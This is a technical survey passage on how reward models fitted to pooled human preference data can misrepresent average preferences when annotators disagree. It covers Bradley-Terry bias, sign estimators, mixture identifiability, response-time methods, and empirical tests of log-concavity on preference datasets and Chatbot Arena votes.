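Most preference data sets pool answers from many anonymous people, so they don't show whether an annotator who contradicts the majority is careless or wants something different. A standard reward model fits one reward function to all of them. Log-concavity makes the best fit easy to find but doesn't guarantee that it matches the average of what people want. When opinions are lopsided, the fitted reward gap between two options can have the opposite sign from the average gap.

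### Averaging over people

If person $u$ has a reward gap of $d_u$ between A and B, the share of a large crowd that picks A is the average of the individual probabilities,

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\mathbb E_u\left[F(d_u)\right].$$

The pooled share generally differs from $F$ at the average gap because $F$ is curved. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. For any one pair of options, some gap reproduces the pooled share exactly, so the mismatch appears only across several pairs.

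Mild disagreement does little harm to log-concavity. Write each person's gap as $d+\eta$, where $d$ is the average gap and $\eta$ is that person's deviation from it. The person picks A when the noise difference $\varepsilon$ is below $d+\eta$, or equivalently when $\varepsilon-\eta<d$. The pooled response function is therefore the distribution function of $\varepsilon-\eta$. If $\eta$ is independent of the noise, the density of $\varepsilon-\eta$ is a convolution,

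$$g(s)=\int f(x)\,h(s-x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the density of $\varepsilon$ and $h$ the density of $-\eta$. If both are log-concave, the integrand is log-concave in $x$ and $s$ jointly, and Prékopa's theorem makes $g$ log-concave too. The pooled response function then inherits the property.

The same argument applies when one person gives several answers, provided the designer knows how the deviations are distributed. The probability of all the answers given the deviations is jointly log-concave in the averages and the deviations. Integrating out the deviations therefore leaves a function that is log-concave in the averages.

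Even so, a designer who ignores the disagreement infers gaps that are too small. If the noise difference and people's gaps are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of 5. A designer who assumes 3 infers 60% of every average gap. If people disagree equally on every pair, all the gaps shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. But suppose everyone agrees that A is better than C by 1, while their gaps between B and C average 1.5 in B's favor, with a standard deviation of 4. The designer then infers gaps over C of 1 for A and 0.9 for B, and ranks A above B even though B is better on average.

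### Two opposed camps

Now suppose the population consists of two equal groups whose gaps are $m$ above and $m$ below the average, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The pooled density is the average of two bell curves, which simplifies to

$$p(x)=\tfrac12\varphi(x-m)+\tfrac12\varphi(x+m)=\varphi(x)\,e^{-m^2/2}\cosh(mx),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Taking logarithms and differentiating twice gives

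$$\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\ln p(x)=-1+\frac{m^2}{\cosh^2(mx)}.$$

The second term is largest at $x=0$, where the whole expression equals $m^2-1$. So the pooled density is log-concave exactly when $m\le1$, that is, when the two groups are at most two noise standard deviations apart.

Polarization can be slightly higher when choices are between two options, because only the response function and its complement must then be log-concave. In a numerical check, the limit was about $m=1.35$.

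Beyond that, the response function has a plateau. With $m=4$, one group almost always picks A and the other almost always picks B over a wide range of average gaps. As the average gap rises from $-2$ to 2, the share choosing A rises only from 48.9% to 51.1%. It then climbs to 75% at a gap of 4 and 98.9% at a gap of 6. A designer who fits Thurstone's model for a single group would infer a gap of 0.03 from the 51.1% share, when the true average is 2.

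When the groups differ in size, the height of the plateau is the share of people who prefer A. On the plateau, the pooled data measure how many people prefer each option but contain almost no information about how strongly they prefer it.

### A unique answer with the wrong sign

A simple example comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*. Most people mildly like an option and a minority strongly dislikes it. Suppose 70% value it at 1 and 30% at $-3$, compared with an alternative that everyone values at 0. The average is $0.7\times1-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so on average people are better off with the alternative. But the pooled probability of choosing the option is

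$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-3)\approx0.526,$$

and the Bradley-Terry fit gives it a reward of $\ln(0.526/0.474)$, or about $+0.10$.

This log-likelihood is strictly concave with a single finite peak, where its curvature is close to the maximum of 0.25. The earlier error bound also holds, since the squared error is 0.092 and the bound is 0.093. This error is small by that measure, but it reverses the recommendation, and more data would only make the designer more confident in the reversed recommendation.

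With these two values, the sign is wrong whenever supporters make up between 66.2% and 75% of the population. Even if opponents valued the option at $-100$, the pooled share would still be 51.2%, because someone who already rejects an option 95% of the time can't reject it much more often.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how the fit weights people when rewards are linear in features. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights point in the direction of

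$$\mathbb E_\beta\left[w(\beta)\,\beta\right],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb E_x\left[\sigma(x\cdot\beta)\bigl(1-\sigma(x\cdot\beta)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is one person's vector of weights. The factor $w(\beta)$ is the average curvature that this person's answers add to the log-likelihood. People with strong preferences answer predictably, which adds little curvature, so the fit discounts them.

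The people who care most still contribute in the limit, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that they are ignored. The factor $w$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the strength of someone's preferences, so their total contribution levels off as their preferences get stronger. With standard normal feature differences, the contribution is 0.21 for a weight vector of length 1, 0.39 for length 10, and never more than 0.40.

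The sign can also be wrong without polarization. Suppose each person's gap is 1 minus a draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that many people mildly favor A and a few strongly dislike it. The exponential density is log-concave, so the pooled response function is too. The average gap is zero, yet people with Bradley-Terry noise would pick A 51.7% of the time. If everyone's gap were 0.01 lower, the average would favor B, but people would still pick A more than half the time.

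These conclusions all assume that everyone has the same amount of noise. Choices reveal a person's reward gap only relative to their own noise, so the 30% may choose more consistently rather than dislike the option more strongly. If they value the option at $-1$ and have a third of the noise, they make the same choices, but the population average is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$ and the pooled fit has the right sign. No amount of choice data can determine which description is right, because that depends on how to compare one person's units of reward with another's.

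### Counting agreements instead of fitting probabilities

As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which picks the reward function that agrees with the most recorded choices. A predicted reward gap of 0.1 counts the same as a gap of 10, so the estimator does not use the probabilities that disagreement distorts.

A reward function that matches the majority on every pair ranks options as the average reward does, provided that every pattern of deviations from the average is as common as its mirror image. To see why, let $g(t)=\mathbb E[\sigma(t+\eta)]$ be the share of all choices that go to A over B when the average reward gap is $t$, where $\eta$ is a person's deviation from that average gap. Symmetry gives $g(0)=\tfrac12$, and $g$ is increasing, so the majority picks A exactly when the average gap favors A.

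Even with symmetry, the standard Bradley-Terry fit can get the direction of the average weights wrong. In a counterexample from the same paper, half of the people put weight 2 on one feature, say accuracy, and $-1$ on another, say brevity. The other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, so the average weights are 1 and 0. If the feature differences are independent standard normal variables, the Bradley-Terry fit gives brevity 23% of the weight it gives accuracy, because it discounts the first group more. The sign estimator recovers the right direction.

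The idea resembles the economist Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) describes that estimator as requiring only that the error term have a median of zero. For pooled choices, this means the crowd must split evenly whenever the average gap is zero. Symmetry guarantees this condition, which the 70/30 population violates. The sign estimator would follow the 52.6% majority there and get the sign wrong too.

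The method also gives up a good deal:

- It recovers the direction of the average weights but not their length, so the designer doesn't learn how large the reward gaps are.
- Its error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four.
- Its objective is flat with sudden jumps, and finding the best fit is computationally hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace each jump with a steep S curve that they sharpen during training. A convex substitute such as the logistic loss would bring back the standard fit and its bias.

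The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another for 43,834 pairs from a public data set. The researchers fitted a weight vector to each persona and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was about 63° for the standard fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8.2%. When the researchers multiplied the variance of the personas' preferences by twelve, which made the differences between personas about 3.5 times as large, these rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

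The improvement is more convincing because the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. But 41° is still a large error, and 200 people simulated by a language model may be more alike than 200 real people.

### What anonymous choices leave out

No method can recover the average reward in general if each person makes one anonymous comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) with a population whose comparisons all look like coin flips. For example, suppose 19.9% of people give option A a reward of 5 and every other option 0, while the rest give A a reward of 0 and every other option 0.5. People pick A over any other option half the time, and they split evenly on all other pairs. The average reward is 0.99 for A and 0.40 for each of the others, but the data don't distinguish A from them.

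Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the ratio between the best achievable average reward and the one a method achieves. If each person's rewards lie between 0 and $\beta$ in noise units, and there are many options, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta=5$. The worst case for a pooled Bradley-Terry fit is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and at most of order $\beta^2$. It can grow exponentially when developers also require the trained language model to stay close to the original one.

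Response times could supply some of the missing information. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence accumulates noisily at an average rate $v$, equal to the reward gap, until it reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. The person picks A with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula, and stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. In the 70/30 example, with $b=\tfrac12$, the opponents would take about 65% as long as the supporters on average.

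Their estimator gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, positive for A and negative for B. They prove that the expected average of these weighted choices equals the average gap, however people's preferences are distributed. The boundary $b$ can be unknown, because it can be inferred from how rare very fast responses are. On simulated data and on an existing data set of choices between payments at different times, the estimator did as well as one that knew the boundary, while the error of a method that used only choices levelled off at a fixed bias.

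The main weakness is the assumption that everyone has the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues equate with assuming the same noise level in the Bradley-Terry model. Response times therefore separate people who are indifferent from people with strong preferences only if everyone is equally careful. The standard data sets for language models also don't record response times, and when people compare long answers, they may spend much of that time reading.

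### Many options and majority cycles

When there are more than two options, the pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, the share of comparisons each option wins against opponents drawn from the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell made this connection, and Shirali and colleagues use it to explain some odd results.

In one of their examples, three equal groups rate summaries of different lengths:

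| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they beat each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the pooled fit ranks them first.

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the designer collects. In another example, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the pooled fit also ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, the pooled fit ranks the first above the second, even with unlimited data.

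Pooled preferences can even be circular. Suppose one third of people rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, all with large gaps in reward. Then about two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, each of the three reward gaps around the circle would have to be $\ln 2$, but under any single reward function the gaps add up to zero. The Bradley-Terry likelihood still has a unique peak, with all three rewards equal, so the designer would conclude that people are indifferent.

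*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how such conflicts depend on the features a reward model uses. A neural reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes a reward from the embedding, so answers with the same embedding must receive the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that the model's excess loss, its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled shares, is the sum of two KL divergences. The embedding loss is the information lost by treating different answers as identical. The agreement cost is the remaining mismatch between the shares visible through the embedding and the best-known or fitted single reward function.

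The circular example shows how embedding loss and agreement cost trade off. With an embedding that separates all three options, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is about 0.057 per comparison. If the embedding doesn't distinguish A from C, the cycle can't be detected, because B beats one of them as often as it loses to the other. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is about 0.057.

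Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss. The bound has two terms, and a finer embedding reduces one but can increase the other. In experiments on simulated data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, adding dimensions to the embedding lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

Disagreement alone can't explain that last result. A finer embedding that keeps all the old distinctions still allows every reward function that the coarser one allowed, so the lowest achievable loss on the pooled shares can't go up. If the total loss rises, the cause must be the way the reward was fitted or a limit on the allowed rewards. The tradeoff does mean that a better embedding can't remove the part of the loss that comes from conflicting preferences, but it isn't a reason to prefer a crude embedding.

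### Giving each group its own rewards

The obvious alternative is a mixture model, which assigns separate rewards to each group. For two groups, the probability of choosing A is

$$\alpha\,\sigma(d_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(d_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the first group's share of the population and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the groups' reward gaps. The likelihood is no longer log-concave, because it adds probabilities before taking the logarithm. Swapping the names of the groups also leaves every probability unchanged, so each best fit with two distinct groups has an equally good twin, as with the swapped hidden units of a neural network. With $k$ distinct groups there are $k!$ such copies.

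Statisticians usually ignore these harmless copies and ask whether the groups are otherwise identifiable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which must hold for all parameter values, from generic identifiability, which can fail on a set of parameter values with zero volume.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise choices among five or more options. Four options are too few when the groups' sizes are unknown, because there are more unknowns than equations. With $n$ options, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pooled shares, which each give one equation, and $2n-1$ unknowns, namely $n-1$ rewards for each group and the share $\alpha$. Four options give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give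 ten for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so they used algebraic geometry to reduce the five-option case to a computer check of one numerical example, then extended the result to more options by induction.

An important exception occurs when two equal groups have exactly opposite rewards. A pair with reward gap $d$ then has a pooled share of $\tfrac12\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\sigma(-d)=\tfrac12$, so the divided population looks the same as an indifferent one. The set of exactly opposed populations has zero volume, but populations near it are almost as hard to analyze. If the split is 51 to 49, a gap of 3 gives a share of 50.91% and a gap of 4 gives 50.96%. Even if a designer knew the split, distinguishing these gaps by two standard errors would take about 2.9 million comparisons of that pair.

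Richer answers help because they link several judgments by the same person. Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite preferences, with gaps of 3 on each of two pairs. A person who sides with the first group on one pair sides with it on the other 91% of the time, compared with 50% in an indifferent population. A few hundred people who each answer both questions would reveal the split. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which Chidambaram and colleagues also call for feedback richer than pairwise choices when the data hide groups with different preferences.

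Rankings provide such links automatically. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that two Plackett-Luce groups are strictly identifiable from any of these kinds of data:

- each person's top three options in order
- top-two rankings together with pairwise choices
- complete rankings of sets of four options
- single choices from sets of two, three and four options

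Pairwise choices alone never make two groups strictly identifiable. Even full rankings may not be enough if there are too few options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) showed in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that $k$ groups are not identifiable with $2k-1$ or fewer options.

Identifiability does not provide a way to find the best fit. A common method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to and fitting each group's rewards. It can stop at a peak in the likelihood that isn't the highest, and Zhao and Xia note that it is unclear whether most such algorithms converge to the truth as data accumulate. They propose matching the observed frequencies of selected rankings instead, and prove that this method converges to the truth for two groups. In the experiment with 200 personas, in which each simulated user answered five questions,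 EM with two groups beat the standard fit, but it did worse with three or five groups. The sign estimator beat EM for every number of groups tested. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the larger models had too little data per group or got stuck at a lower peak.

### Reward models for more than one kind of person

Some recent methods do not identify groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents a population by a small weighted collection of reward functions that together explain the conflicting judgments. It adds one reward function at a time, training each on the errors that the earlier ones leave. Different collections can reproduce the same share of people preferring each option in a pair, so the individual functions need not correspond to real groups of people.

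Other methods learn in advance what people tend to disagree about, then fit each new person separately. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a shared set of preference directions from anonymous data and uses a few questions to place a new user among them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's rewards from a few example choices, assuming that each type of person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards.

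If the directions are fixed and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them, the likelihood is log-concave again, because the only unknowns are that person's weights and the reward gaps are linear in them. Learning the directions from the crowd is the difficult, non-concave part. With only a few answers per person, a prior will still strongly influence the weights.

The data may also exaggerate disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish lasting differences between people from answers people gave only because they had to choose. An even split could come from two camps with firm views or from one group that finds the options equally good or impossible to compare. If people could decline to choose, the two camps would still split between the options, while most of the undecided group would pick neither.

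## How well does human feedback fit the condition?

Only data can show whether people's choices follow a log-concave response function, and none of the studies below tests this directly. They measure, for example, how often annotators agree or how well the Bradley-Terry model fits. Several of the departures they found are compatible with log-concavity.

### What choices can reveal about the shape

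If people pick A over B 80% of the time, an experimenter can't infer the shape of the response function from that share alone, because every candidate function reaches 80% at some reward gap. Inferring the shape requires measuring how the share changes as the gap changes, so the experimenter needs to know the gaps from a source other than the choices.

One source is an independent scale, such as the brightness of a light or an amount of money. The experimenter varies the gap between two options on that scale, plots the logarithm of the share of choices against it, and checks whether the curve bends upward anywhere. The result depends on using the right scale. If a person values each extra $100 less than the last, a curve plotted against dollars has a different shape from one plotted against rewards.

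Overlapping comparisons can replace the scale, because reward gaps must add up. Suppose one response function applies to every pair and nobody leans toward the option listed first, so that $F(0)=\tfrac12$. Suppose also that A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. If $1-F$ is log-concave, then

$$P(C\text{ over }A)\ \le\ 2\,P(B\text{ over }A)\,P(C\text{ over }B).$$

This is because the logarithm of $1-F$ is concave, so widening a gap by a fixed amount reduces the worse option's probability of winning by at least as large a factor when the gap starts out wider. At a gap of zero, that probability is one half, and widening the gap by the distance between B and C multiplies it by $2P(C\text{ over }B)$. Widening the gap between A and B by the same distance therefore multiplies the probability by at most $2P(C\text{ over }B)$.

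For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, C can beat A at most 8% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 5.9% and Thurstone's model 4.6%.

A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model but flips 5% of their answers breaks this rule only when the gaps between options are large. With gaps of 2 between neighboring options, B beats A 15.7% of the time and C beats B equally often, so under the rule C should beat A at most 4.9% of the time, but it does so 6.6% of the time. Detecting this excess at two standard errors takes about 1,300 comparisons of each pair. With gaps of 1, the limit is 17.1% and the actual figure is 15.7%, so the same person satisfies the rule. At this flip rate, a violation appears only once the best option beats the worst about 90% of the time.

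### Perception and choices with a known reward

Perception experiments come closest to meeting these requirements, because the experimenter controls the stimulus and can ask one person the same question hundreds of times. Psychologists who fit response curves to such data often let the curves level off below 100%, since even practiced observers occasionally miss an obvious stimulus. Such a curve can't be log-concave over its whole range.

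Lapses are hard to rule out. Someone with a flip rate of 3% would still make no mistakes on 100 obvious trials about 5% of the time, and at that rate log-concavity fails for gaps above 1.74. So for perception, log-concavity is a reasonable approximation when the stimuli are hard to tell apart, but doubtful when they are easy to tell apart.

Outside perception studies, researchers know the true reward less often, and a reward programmed into a task may not be the one people judge by. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used the programmed reward to check people's comparisons of how a simulated robot hand handled a pen. People's answers contradicted that reward 60% of the time in one data set and 55% in another. Random answers would contradict it 50% of the time, so lapses alone can't explain the higher rates. Unless the excess is a sampling accident, the annotators were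 judging something other than the programmed reward. These data therefore can't show how choices depend on the rewards people had in mind.

### Rankings of sushi and candidates

One of the few comparisons between noise shapes used rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that a model with normal noise fitted sushi and election rankings better than the Plackett-Luce model did. In the sushi data, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds. The researchers fitted both models to random samples of 10 to 50 rankings and tested them on 100 others.

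With 50 rankings, the normal model raised the log-probability of the 100 sushi rankings by 40.1, which made a typical ranking about 1.5 times as probable. For the election, the gain was 87.4. With only 10 rankings, the results were too variable to show which model was better.

The normal model's advantage on the sushi data doesn't show that the noise is normally distributed, because that model also gave each option its own spread, while Plackett-Luce gives them all the same one. Some kinds of sushi may divide people more than others. The advantage was also within the margin of error on the criterion that penalizes extra parameters most heavily.

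Comparing normal noise with the Gumbel noise behind Plackett-Luce does not test log-concavity, because both have log-concave densities. A test would need to include a model with heavy-tailed noise, such as Student t noise. If that model predicted new rankings better than every log-concave model, that would be evidence against log-concavity.

### Agreement and error rates for language model answers

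Annotators who compare language model answers agree with each other fairly often. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, found agreement of nearly 80% among its human annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81% agreement for human annotation of objective questions and 76% for subjective ones.

Such figures say little about the response function. If two people independently give the majority answer with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 80% when $p$ is 88.7%. Three very different populations would produce this:

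- Everyone has a reward gap of 2.06 and Bradley-Terry noise.
- Everyone sees a huge gap but flips 11.3% of their answers.
- A firm majority of 88.7% prefers A and a firm minority prefers B.

Only the first has a log-concave response function over all gaps.

Estimates of the error rate vary even more than their definitions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) states, citing earlier work, that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in four public data sets. The last column shows the largest gap at which the log-likelihood stays concave for both answers under a flip model with that error rate.

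| Data set | Comparisons | Estimated share of wrong labels | Largest gap with concavity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% | 2.11 |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% | 1.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% | 0.22 |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% | 0.04 |

If these were true flip rates, log-concavity would be useful for the first two data sets and almost useless for the last two. But the high figures probably include close calls and minority tastes as well as mistakes. If 47.77% of the SHP labels were random flips, no reward model could correctly predict more than about 52% of held-out labels, a limit that is easy to test.

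### When the same person answers twice

Asking a person the same question twice separates that person's inconsistency from disagreement between people, but widely used preference data sets seldom include repeated questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two data sets that contain repeated or similar items, but both record ratings on a 100-point scale instead of choices.

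In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, there are 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person judged two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

These figures allow a rough test of whether the noise density is log-concave. If every rating had independent noise from the same log-concave density, the share of pairs that differ by more than $t$ points would fall at least as fast as an exponential as $t$ grows. This share falls from 100% to about 20% over the first 15 points, so it would have to fall by at least another factor of five over the next 15. Differences of 15 points or more would then average at most 24 points. But the 44 such differences between ratings of identical items averaged 35 points, and the largest was 90.

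The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 19.9% also covers items that were only nearly identical. But for log-concave noise to produce an average of 35, at least 47% of the identical pairs would have had to differ by 15 points or more. The pooled noise in these ratings therefore probably has heavier tails than log-concavity allows. Each person's own noise could still be log-concave, because mixing steady raters with erratic ones also produces heavy tails.

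Some of the inconsistency isn't random noise. In PluriHarms, a data set of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave a score of 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to the same request in different words. Among 281 pairs of ratings of equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 35.7% of all 673 PluriHarms pairs differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because 392 of the 673 pairs compared prompts that differed in harmfulness.

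The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. A model that adds symmetric noise to a shared reward would not predict this. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

### Do the answers fit a single reward scale?

If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of rewards fits all three choices. But noise alone can produce such cycles. A person who flips a coin for every comparison produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, and a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model does so in 12.7% of triples whose rewards are spaced 1 apart.

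*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often language models violated transitivity when judging long answers to questions, and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures don't concern people, and random utility models can produce similar rates. Evidence against a single reward scale has to come from many repeated choices in which A is usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A.

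*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* looked for such a pattern in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. The part of the log-odds that violated this rule made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone ($p=0.008$).

This result relies on the logistic curve, so it doesn't prove that preferences are circular. Under Thurstone's model, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A beats C 95.4% of the time. The log-odds of the first two comparisons add up to 2.77, but the log-odds of A beating C are 3.03. This mismatch appears even though every choice comes from one set of rewards and a log-concave response function. The votes also mix many people and prompts, which can itself create cycles.

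These votes also can't test for lapses. The most lopsided pair had log-odds of about 1.8, so the stronger model won about 86% of the time. A 5% flip rate violates the upset rule only once that win rate reaches about 90%.

The Bradley-Terry model fails other tests too. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested it on seven games and about 1.5 million Arena votes by adding terms to the model. The added terms improved the fit more than chance would in all eight data sets, with $p=0.001$ for Arena.

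With so many votes, though, a test can detect a tiny misfit. Tang and colleagues also compared how well several rating systems predicted the next Arena vote. Always predicting 50% gives an average loss of 0.693. Elo, which updates Bradley-Terry scores after each result, had a loss of 0.6607. TrueSkill, which uses a normal response function, had 0.6611, and a method that estimated each pair's win rate separately had 0.6619. The logistic and normal curves predict almost equally well here, so we can't learn much about the response function's exact shape from these data.

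### Similar answers get more decisive votes

A more specific departure appears when the two options are similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to compare two models' head-to-head results with those their scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

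A multiplier on each reward gap measured the effect and varied with how closely the models were related. It was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller data set from a year later showed an effect in the same direction. Answers with similar wording also got more decisive votes, perhaps because people can compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

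No single response function can express this, because two pairs with the same reward gap have different choice probabilities. But as with a person's steadiness, the likelihood stays log-concave in the rewards if the designer fixes the multipliers in advance. Correlated noise is another possible explanation, and it doesn't necessarily break log-concavity either.

For unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of log-odds implied by shared opponents, very close to the 1 that Bradley-Terry predicts. Among the closest fifth of pairs, the slope was 1.08. Lapses could cause this, since with 5% of choices flipped, two nearly equal models that each beat a shared opponent 71% of the time would show a slope of about 1.05. But a log-concave response function with exponential tails would give a slope of about 1.4 there, so a slope above 1 is not evidence against log-concavity.

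Circular preferences seem to matter little in these votes. Models that allowed for them reduced the prediction loss by at most 0.02% and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs that weren't in their training data.

Bakshi and colleagues also had language models choose among three answers. When an unrelated third answer was replaced with a near-copy of one of the other two, the copy took votes mainly from the original, which raised the odds of the other answer being chosen over the original by about 10%. When they compared choices within each prompt, the shift was only about 3% and could have been chance.

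It isn't clear how much of this applies to reward models, which score individual answers to a prompt, whereas Arena scores a model across all prompts. In a data set where people compared summaries, pairs written by the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

Tests on published preference data may also make people look more consistent than they are, because some of it is cleaned before release. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline, for example, checks the labels for cycles and corrects or down-weights comparisons that conflict with a trusted reward model. A good Bradley-Terry fit to such data partly reflects the cleaning.

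### Demonstrations by simulated people

Evidence about demonstrations comes mostly from simulations, because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's actual one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people for this reason. They modeled eight departures from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and random noise, in small environments with 64 possible reward functions.

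When the designer wrongly assumed that a biased person was merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than the designer's beliefs before seeing any behavior. Knowing the type of bias often prevented most of the error, even when the designer misjudged its strength.

When the bias was modeled correctly, some level of it revealed more about the rewards than perfect planning did in seven of the eight models. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road when speed mattered enough to them, so their behavior was better evidence of what they wanted.

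However, informative behavior doesn't always produce a log-concave likelihood, because an action can rule out most reward functions and still leave two separate groups of plausible ones. The researchers computed the exact probability of each of the 64 reward functions but reported only the probability of the true one. They could have used the same calculations to check whether the likelihood dipped and rose again between neighboring rewards.

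### Options the person never considered

A designer can also be wrong about which options a person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

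In simulated gridworlds, this kind of mistake usually did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch. The worst results came when the person had missed the best option and had also considered options that the robot left out. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list of options included everything the person had considered. The 2.06 average was high because of a few very large losses, and it is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases. In the worst cases, the person chose the least bad of several poor routes, but that route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

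Log-concavity does not prevent this error. If rewards are linear in the parameters and choices follow the usual exponential formula, the likelihood is log-concave for any fixed list of options, including the wrong one. The shopper's choice and the robot's model can both satisfy the condition while the robot infers the reverse of the shopper's preference. The KL divergence in the earlier error bound is large because, given the true rewards, the robot's model predicts that the shopper will buy the cheaper packet.

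### Steadiness differs by type of feedback

People may also be steadier in some kinds of feedback than in others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured steadiness separately for each kind by giving people a reward function and asking them to act on it. They then used the measured value to infer other rewards.

Seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers added slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. The comparisons were nearly perfect, so using the measured steadiness made little difference there, but it improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations. In simulations, assuming too much steadiness did more harm than assuming too little, because the designer then trusted people's mistakes too much.

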